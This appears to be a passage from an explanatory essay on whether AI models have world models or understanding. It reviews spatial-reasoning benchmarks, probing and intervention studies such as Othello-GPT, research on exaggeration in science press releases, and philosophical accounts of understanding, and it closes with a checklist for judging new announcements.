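The table also supports part of the Cambrian-S claim, because it shows that the model uses the content of short videos. The video adds 19.2 points to its score on the original test and 26.0 on the corrected one. Removing the same share of questions at random left the difference at 19.4, so the filters removed questions that hid the video's contribution. Yang and colleagues themselves reported that Cambrian-S kept its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the corrected test, 59.9% to 49.1%. On route planning, a type of question missing from its training data, it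 scored 41.8%, compared with 28.3% for guessing, so its training did more than teach it the usual answers.

Scores on the original and corrected tests are not directly comparable, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues also did not rerun their procedure on the remaining questions, and a blind score of 32 suggests that some shortcuts remain.

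### Geometry from playing Snake

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Play to Generalize* that a model improved at mathematics and geometry by playing two simple games. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts pictures and text, by rewarding correct answers in the games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a flat 10 by 10 grid. In Rotation, the model receives two pictures of an object and has to determine whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

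The table gives average accuracy on tests that the model was not trained for. The last column covers counting and arithmetic questions about pictures of simple three-dimensional objects. Other researchers trained MM-Eureka, a version of the same model, on mathematics problems.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Object scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
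| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 |
| Both games | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Snake as text, without pictures | 48.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| MM-Eureka | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 |

The trained model scored about 3 points higher than the untrained model in mathematics, 12 in geometry and 27 on the object scenes. The row with random moves is a good control. Practice with the format of the game brought little gain, so the model had to learn something about playing well to improve more.

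The Decoder's *AI learns math reasoning by playing Snake and Tetris-like games* reported that the game-trained model's geometry performance was nearly double MM-Eureka's, but added that this was partly due to MM-Eureka's weak results on one test. MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on that test, while the untrained model scored 45.6%. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka scored 53.1% and the game-trained model scored 51.0%.

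After training, the model was right 71.9% of the time in the Rotation game, where guessing would give 50%. The game used pictures of three-dimensional objects, so this score is not evidence that a model can acquire three-dimensional skill from flat games. The game was also a weak test of three-dimensional skill, because each object turned around an axis pointing at the viewer. The second picture therefore looked like the first one turned on a table, and the hidden sides stayed hidden.

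Snake is a better candidate because it is flat, yet training on it raised the score on the object scenes by 27.7 points. But training on written coordinates, without pictures, raised the score by 25.2 points, and training on mathematics problems raised it by almost as much. More likely, all these kinds of training taught the model to work through a problem in more steps, which helps with counting and arithmetic. Its answers did become longer as training went on. The model trained on both games averaged 65.7 on four tests that focus on vision, almost the same as its 65.8 before that training.

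### Frontier models and people

In 2024, the leading models were very poor at some spatial tasks. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) answered its title question "Not yet" after testing models on 15 tasks adapted from research on people and animals. In some, the model watched a walk through a building and then had to point to a landmark or pick the right map. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in the tasks below.

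| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a landmark | 82.8% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
| Choosing the right map | 96.6% | 33.3% | 27.5% |
| Recognising a rotated shape | 78.5% | 33.3% | 29.9% |
| Taking another viewpoint | 80.0% | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| Finding targets in a grid | 95.0% | 70.2% | 90.5% |

The conclusion that frontier models "lack spatial cognition" was too broad. When the grid consisted of text characters instead of pictures, GPT-4o found the targets 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than people (96.0%). The tasks it failed mostly required imagining a change of viewpoint or putting together a layout from many views.

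Newer models are much better at some of these tasks. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (November 2026) tested old and new models on 500 questions about 20 filmed scenes.

| Model | Rotation | Depth | Distance | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 69.9% | 17.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 High | 56.6% | 92.8% | 17.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 97.6% | 33.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra High | 72.3% | 91.6% | 27.4% | 71.8% |

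Accuracy on rotation more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, but distance remained difficult for every model. The top two models' scores differ by only 12 questions out of 500, which is weak evidence of which is better.

People still outscored AI models in the comparisons published earlier in 2026. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% on a visualisation task where people had scored about 79% and the best earlier model 36%. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tested a broader set of tasks, on which people scored 87.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0%. The gap was widest in the category labelled "understanding" (85.7% against 44.3%) and narrower in "interaction" (87.6% against 69.7%). *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) found that leading models were strong at mapping a scene but weaker at reasoning about what its objects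 are for. All three studies predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed.

Long videos are harder for AI models. Gu and colleagues collected 442 real videos, some more than four hours long, partly because the Cambrian-S tests had relied on joined clips. Most questions in their test offer four answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 34.5, but results varied widely by task. On questions about the order in which the camera had passed four places, Gemini was right 63.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

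Gu and colleagues conclude that models lack the mechanisms to combine objects, places and their own movement into a single model of the world. The scores don't establish this, because most models received only 128 frames from each video. The average video lasts 39 minutes, so the frames were 18 seconds apart, long enough to walk 25 metres. Even a person might struggle to tell from them which way the camera was moving. Gu and colleagues also report that turning the view lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy at ordering places from 26.0% to 24.9%, and call this "spatial collapse". But if a model is already guessing, its accuracy can hardly fall. A model can also score low because it doesn't use information it has, as the experiments with image encoders showed.

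The comparison of first and last appearances is more informative. Cambrian-S ordered objects correctly by first appearance 50.7% of the time, but by last appearance only 30.0% of the time. The model clearly did better than guessing when ordering by first appearance, and it got worse when it had to replace an early observation with a later one.

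## The recurring steps from evidence to overstatement

Treating a test score as an ability is one of several ways people claim more than researchers measured. The table shows the highest rung each case reached on the ladder of claims (correlated, decodable, causally used, reliable in new situations, understood).

| Case | Announcement | Highest rung reached | Step that went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
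| Minecraft network | First network to create its own map | Decodable | Decodable to used |
| Othello-GPT | LLMs build world models | Causally used | One small network to LLMs in general |
| MIT's three studies | Language models develop an understanding of reality; generative AI has no coherent one | Decodable (robot programs); reliable despite detours (one street network) | Small networks to AI in general, in both directions |
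| Llama-2 map and Brown's study | A literal map of the world; a basic understanding of the real world | Decodable, with a preliminary sign of use in Brown's study | Striking map to internal structure; decodable to used |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generators build a three-dimensional scene | Causally used, mainly for positions across the picture | Rough depth map to complete scene |
| Sora | A simulator of the physical world | None: selected videos | Realistic images to physics |
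| Genie | A world model that simulates collisions and aerodynamics | None: demonstrations | Realistic images to physics; shift between senses of "world model" |
| Cambrian-S | A first step towards spatial supersensing | None: good scores on short videos, but counting failed when rooms repeated | Test score to ability |

"None" means that no published test placed the system on the ladder; the system may still have the ability. Claims based on strong evidence can also be overstated. The Othello edits are among the best evidence in the table, and Ng drew one of the broadest conclusions from them.

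### Steps about the inside of a network

Each step leaves out a premise. One step infers that a network represents a fact about the environment because something inside the network varies with that fact. The missing premise is that the network responds to the fact itself and not to something that usually accompanies it. Researchers can test this with inputs in which the two do not occur together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a good example. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A direction for bridges or famous landmarks would have done the same, so they also checked that the strongest responses occurred only when the input involved this particular bridge.

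Information that can be decoded from a model's activations is used only if later layers depend on it. In their definition of world models, Li and colleagues imagine activations with two parts, one of which contains a perfect model of the environment, while the later layers use only the other. A probe would find the world model even though it has no effect on the output. Intervening on the decoded information, and comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size, tests whether the output depends on it. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" if it determines the output entirely, and think it unlikely that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. Anyone who claims causal use should therefore specify which part of the output depends on the world model.

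The method used to produce a striking map may have supplied some of its structure, so the map is good evidence only if the same method gives a much poorer result where the structure is absent. Beckmann and Queloz took the directions that linear probes had found for the squares of the Othello board, reduced them to two dimensions and obtained a recognisable grid. But they note that the original Othello researchers had found a weaker, more jumbled board pattern even with probes trained on random projections of the moves. Part of the grid may therefore come from the method.

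The same caution applies to heatmaps, unless the colors record the results of interventions, as they do in one from the Othello paper. Each square's color shows how much less likely the predicted move becomes when the researchers change the network's record of that square.

Generalising from a small network to large models is reasonable if they share the features that produced the result. One small network can also refute a claim that no network can do something, which was Jin and Rinard's aim in training one on robot programs, but a broader conclusion requires repeating the experiment on the systems in question. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly, a simple organism that biologists study in the hope of learning about others, though they still have to check whether a finding in flies holds in people.

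### Steps about predictions, pictures and scores

Accurate prediction establishes a correct model of what is possible if it is perfect after every possible history, as Vafa and colleagues proved for legal moves and routes. Otherwise, researchers need situations in which the correct model and a cruder rule make different predictions, such as a forced detour. A theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, seems to justify inferring a correct model from accurate prediction, but Li and colleagues point out that the proof relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

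Realistic images don't show that a model has learned physics, because many physical errors are too small for viewers to notice. A ball dropped from two metres lands after √(2 × 2/9.81) ≈ 0.64 seconds. If gravity in a generated video were 20% too weak, the ball would land after 0.71 seconds, about two frames later at 30 frames per second. Few viewers would notice, but a robot using that timing to catch a real ball might miss. Comparing the generated video with a filmed drop, as in Physics-IQ, would reveal the error.

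A test score shows an ability if nothing simpler produces the same score. Researchers can check this by running the best simple method they can think of, removing the input that the ability is supposed to need, or changing the test so that a shortcut fails but the ability still works. Repeating the rooms in the Cambrian-S counting test is an example of the last check.

Shifting between senses of "world model" makes an argument faulty, whatever the evidence. For example, a generator's makers call it a world model because its frames respond to key presses. Engineers use world models to predict the results of actions, so the generator seems suitable for planning. Each sentence may be true, but "world model" changes meaning between them. Replacing the term with its definition in each sentence shows the difference. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) does this when it leaves out video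 and game generators because its discussion concerns only internal representations.

### From one failure to no model at all

The reverse error is to conclude from a system's failure that it has no model. This error appears in MIT's headline about generative AI and in Marcus's claim that Sora models no physics. The conclusion follows only if every model of the environment, even a partial or inaccurate one, would have prevented the failure.

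People's mental maps show why this is rarely true. Many people assume that Reno is east of Los Angeles because Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is farther west. These people still have a model of the United States, even though it contains an error.

Networks can also mix methods. For example, Othello-GPT's model of the board explains only part of its behavior. To support a claim that a system lacks a world model, researchers would have to show that it does no better than a method without the relevant information, and that reasonably powerful probes cannot recover this information from its activations. Even then, the claim would cover only the environment they tested.

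### How the wording grows stronger

Small changes of verb can turn a finding into a much stronger claim. When a probe recovers a player's position from a network's activations, writers may then say that the network "encodes" the position, then that it "has a map", and then that the AI "knows where it is". In the eight cases, the biggest changes often came after the paper was written. For example, Jin and Rinard tried to refute one hypothesis about language models, and MIT News announced that these models develop their own understanding of reality.

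The best measurements of this process come from health research, not AI. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. The study looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than in the paper, stronger causal claims from correlational studies, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations.

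They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is weaker than "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which is weaker than "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A release counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than the paper's claim.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, repeated it with 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019).

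| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Exaggerated press releases | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals, cells or simulations to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
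| Animals, cells or simulations to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

For causal claims in 2011, 81% of news was exaggerated when the press release was, compared with 18% when it was not, so the odds were about 20 times higher. The pattern held in the later sample for causal claims and for conclusions about people, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that advice differed because of how they defined exaggeration. Under their definition, a press officer who added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would be exaggerating if the paper did not contain that warning.

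Both studies were observational, so they can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Inferring causes from observational data is a mistake the researchers were counting. A surprising result might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, or a scientist might make the stronger claim to both.

Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more news coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The later sample also showed no significant difference, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times more likely to lead to news.

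These studies use the paper as the baseline, but the paper may itself be exaggerated. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* examined 41 medical trials for "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. It found spin in 17 of the papers' abstracts, and in 16 of those cases the same spin appeared in the press release and the news. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, three had press releases with it. The Llama-2 map fits this pattern, because the claim of a "literal" world model came from the researchers themselves.

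### What studies of AI coverage measured

The closest AI study measured how human a system sounds, not whether a claim goes beyond the evidence. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, took sentences about a "system", "model" or "algorithm", hid that word, and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score of a sentence is

*A* = ln[P("he", "she" or similar) / P("it" or similar)],

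so a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one. They applied this to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and to 13,719 news headlines that cited some of them. The headlines scored higher on average, including when the researchers compared them only with the papers they cited. The abstracts' scores had also risen over 15 years, while the headlines showed no significant trend.

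A sentence can describe a model in human terms and still be accurate. "The model struggles with long videos" would score higher for human language than "the model's accuracy is low on long videos", but it reports the same result. The study shows that news headlines use more human terms than papers do, which makes claims of understanding sound natural, but not how often the headlines exaggerate.

The wording of the papers is changing too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a modified version of the same measure to abstracts that mention large language models. The share of these abstracts with at least one sentence that treats a technical system as human rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted words that stress qualities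 such as novelty and importance in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. Some of the increase may be justified, since a word count doesn't measure whether a result is new or important.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about language models in health. Most did not describe the models in human terms. But fewer than 3% of the news articles and press releases explained how the models generate text, so readers had little help judging claims about what goes on inside the models.

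Reporters also depend on companies for material. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study tied nearly 60% of British articles on AI to industry products, initiatives or announcements. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a more critical press. It reports that a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023 found more nuance than critics of AI journalism had assumed.

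Sumner and colleagues graded each health claim in the paper, the press release and the news, but none of these studies did this for AI claims.

### McDermott's warning about names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described part of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott called these "wishful mnemonics" because they describe the ability the programmer hopes the program has. Someone who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they still have to show, and may mislead others and, above all, themselves. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead, then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

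The suggestion to give a system a meaningless name still works. A reader told that "Google DeepMind has released a G0034" has no reason to believe that the system can predict collisions. The company would have to say that the system generates video that responds to key presses, and then report how often the collisions are right. "Spatial supersensing" and "world simulator" are also names for goals, and the makers of the systems given these names said that they had not reached those goals.

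Computer "memory" is a borrowed word that causes little confusion, because everyone can check that it stores data and returns them. "Understanding" has no agreed check of this kind. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing verbs with care when the subject of a sentence is a technical system. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives reporters similar advice and lists attributing agency to AI as the first pitfall.

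### Does tracking the world amount to understanding it?

Even if researchers avoid all these mistakes and show that a network tracks an environment and uses what it tracks, whether the network understands that environment is partly a philosophical question. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model, meaning a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which these change, falls short of human understanding. They reject the inference that a system understands because it has a world model, though they do not deny that AI systems could understand. They give three examples.

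The first comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips over the first one. If the chain reaction finds a divisor, a certain row of dominoes falls, but for 641 that row never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, we can explain why one of them stayed up only by noting that its neighbors did too, whereas the helpful explanation is that 641 is prime.

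Mathematical proofs are another example. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi mention Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can verify the proof easily but struggle to understand it.

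The last example is Karl Popper's. To explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons jump between fixed orbits. In Popper's view, someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know what problem they solved does not understand the theory as a solution to that problem.

A defender of the theory could add the missing facts to the model, so that "641 is prime" becomes one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that the defender could then explain away any failure by adding more states, so the theory could never be refuted. This is a good objection to the general thesis that understanding always consists of having a world model, but it is weaker against a particular claim, because researchers can state such a claim in advance and test it.

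Suppose a network predicts, for each whole number from 2 to 1,000, whether the row that signals a divisor will fall. A network that only checks whether the number is a larger multiple of 2, 3 or 5 would be right 90% of the time. It would be wrong about the 100 composite numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, such as 49 and 77. The claim that a network represents primality would have passed tests it could have failed if the network was right about those 100 numbers without having trained on them, and if editing its supposed record of primality changed its predictions accordingly.

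The examples also set a high standard for understanding, since most people can find their way around a kitchen but could not follow Zagier's proof. The examples show that tracking states is not enough to understand a proof or a physical theory, but they don't show that a system that tracks a room has no understanding of the room. Gupta and Pruthi quote Ng among those who link world models to understanding, but Ng claimed something more modest than human-level understanding.

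### Graded kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz defend claims of the more modest kind. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models:

- Conceptual understanding: a single internal feature unites different descriptions of the same thing, as in the case of the Golden Gate Bridge.
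- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects features into facts and, in some cases, updates them as things change. Othello-GPT is the main example of updating.
- Principled understanding: the model replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure that covers all of them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 on reaching 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did poorly on new ones. After much longer training, it was right about nearly all of them. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score that works roughly like this:

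score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where the sum runs over five different values of *k*. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One value of *k* would not be enough in practice. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With *k* = 20, that answer scores only 0.44, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998, because 20 × 17 = 340 is almost exactly three full turns (339). Adding the cosines together makes the correct answer stand out.

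The network's procedure is much more than a table of memorised sums. But the domino computer also contains a general procedure that covers every case, and few people would say that the dominoes understand prime numbers. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its procedure from examples, while a person designed the domino computer. Understanding would then depend on a system's history. If an engineer wrote the same numbers into a second network by hand, the two would behave identically, but only the trained one would understand addition. Some philosophers would accept this, but others would take it as evidence against the definition.

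Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. Someone with the right knowledge could find jet streams in the climate model's numbers even if no variable in it stands for a jet stream, but nobody would say that it understands jet streams. They answer that linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's internal state, that the directions for the squares form a grid, and that editing the board in that internal state changes the model's moves. The edits are the strongest answer, since the grid may partly come from the method used to find it.

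A system doesn't understand something merely because one of its internal states tracks that thing and affects what the system does. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating, and bending it by hand changes what the heating does. Unlike the thermostat, Othello-GPT combines information about many squares to find legal moves, including on boards it has never encountered. The case for understanding therefore depends on how much information a system combines and how well it can do this in new situations, both of which are matters of degree.

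The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gupta and Pruthi ask whether world models amount to *human-level* understanding, while Beckmann and Queloz describe simpler kinds and stress that language models also rely on shallow heuristics. Both accept that Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board. Neither argument supports a headline that AI understands reality or that it understands nothing. Graded terms such as "state-of-the-world understanding" are more informative because they specify what kind of structure researchers found and where. But a press release could easily shorten "state-of-the-world understanding of an Othello board" to "understanding of the world".

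### Questions to ask of a new announcement

1. Which environment does the claim concern, and what does "world model" or "understanding" mean in it?
2. Did the researchers test the system in the headline or a small network that they trained themselves?
3. If a probe found the information, how well did the same probe do on the raw input and on an untrained network?
4. Did anyone change the activations, and did the output change as predicted, more than after a random change of the same size?
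5. Who chose the examples, and how many attempts did they leave out?
6. What would a simple method without the ability score on the same test?
7. Does the result hold when the situation differs from the training data?
8. If the news is about a failure, could a system with a partial or inaccurate model have failed in the same way?
9. Does the paper make the claim in the headline, and in equally strong words?
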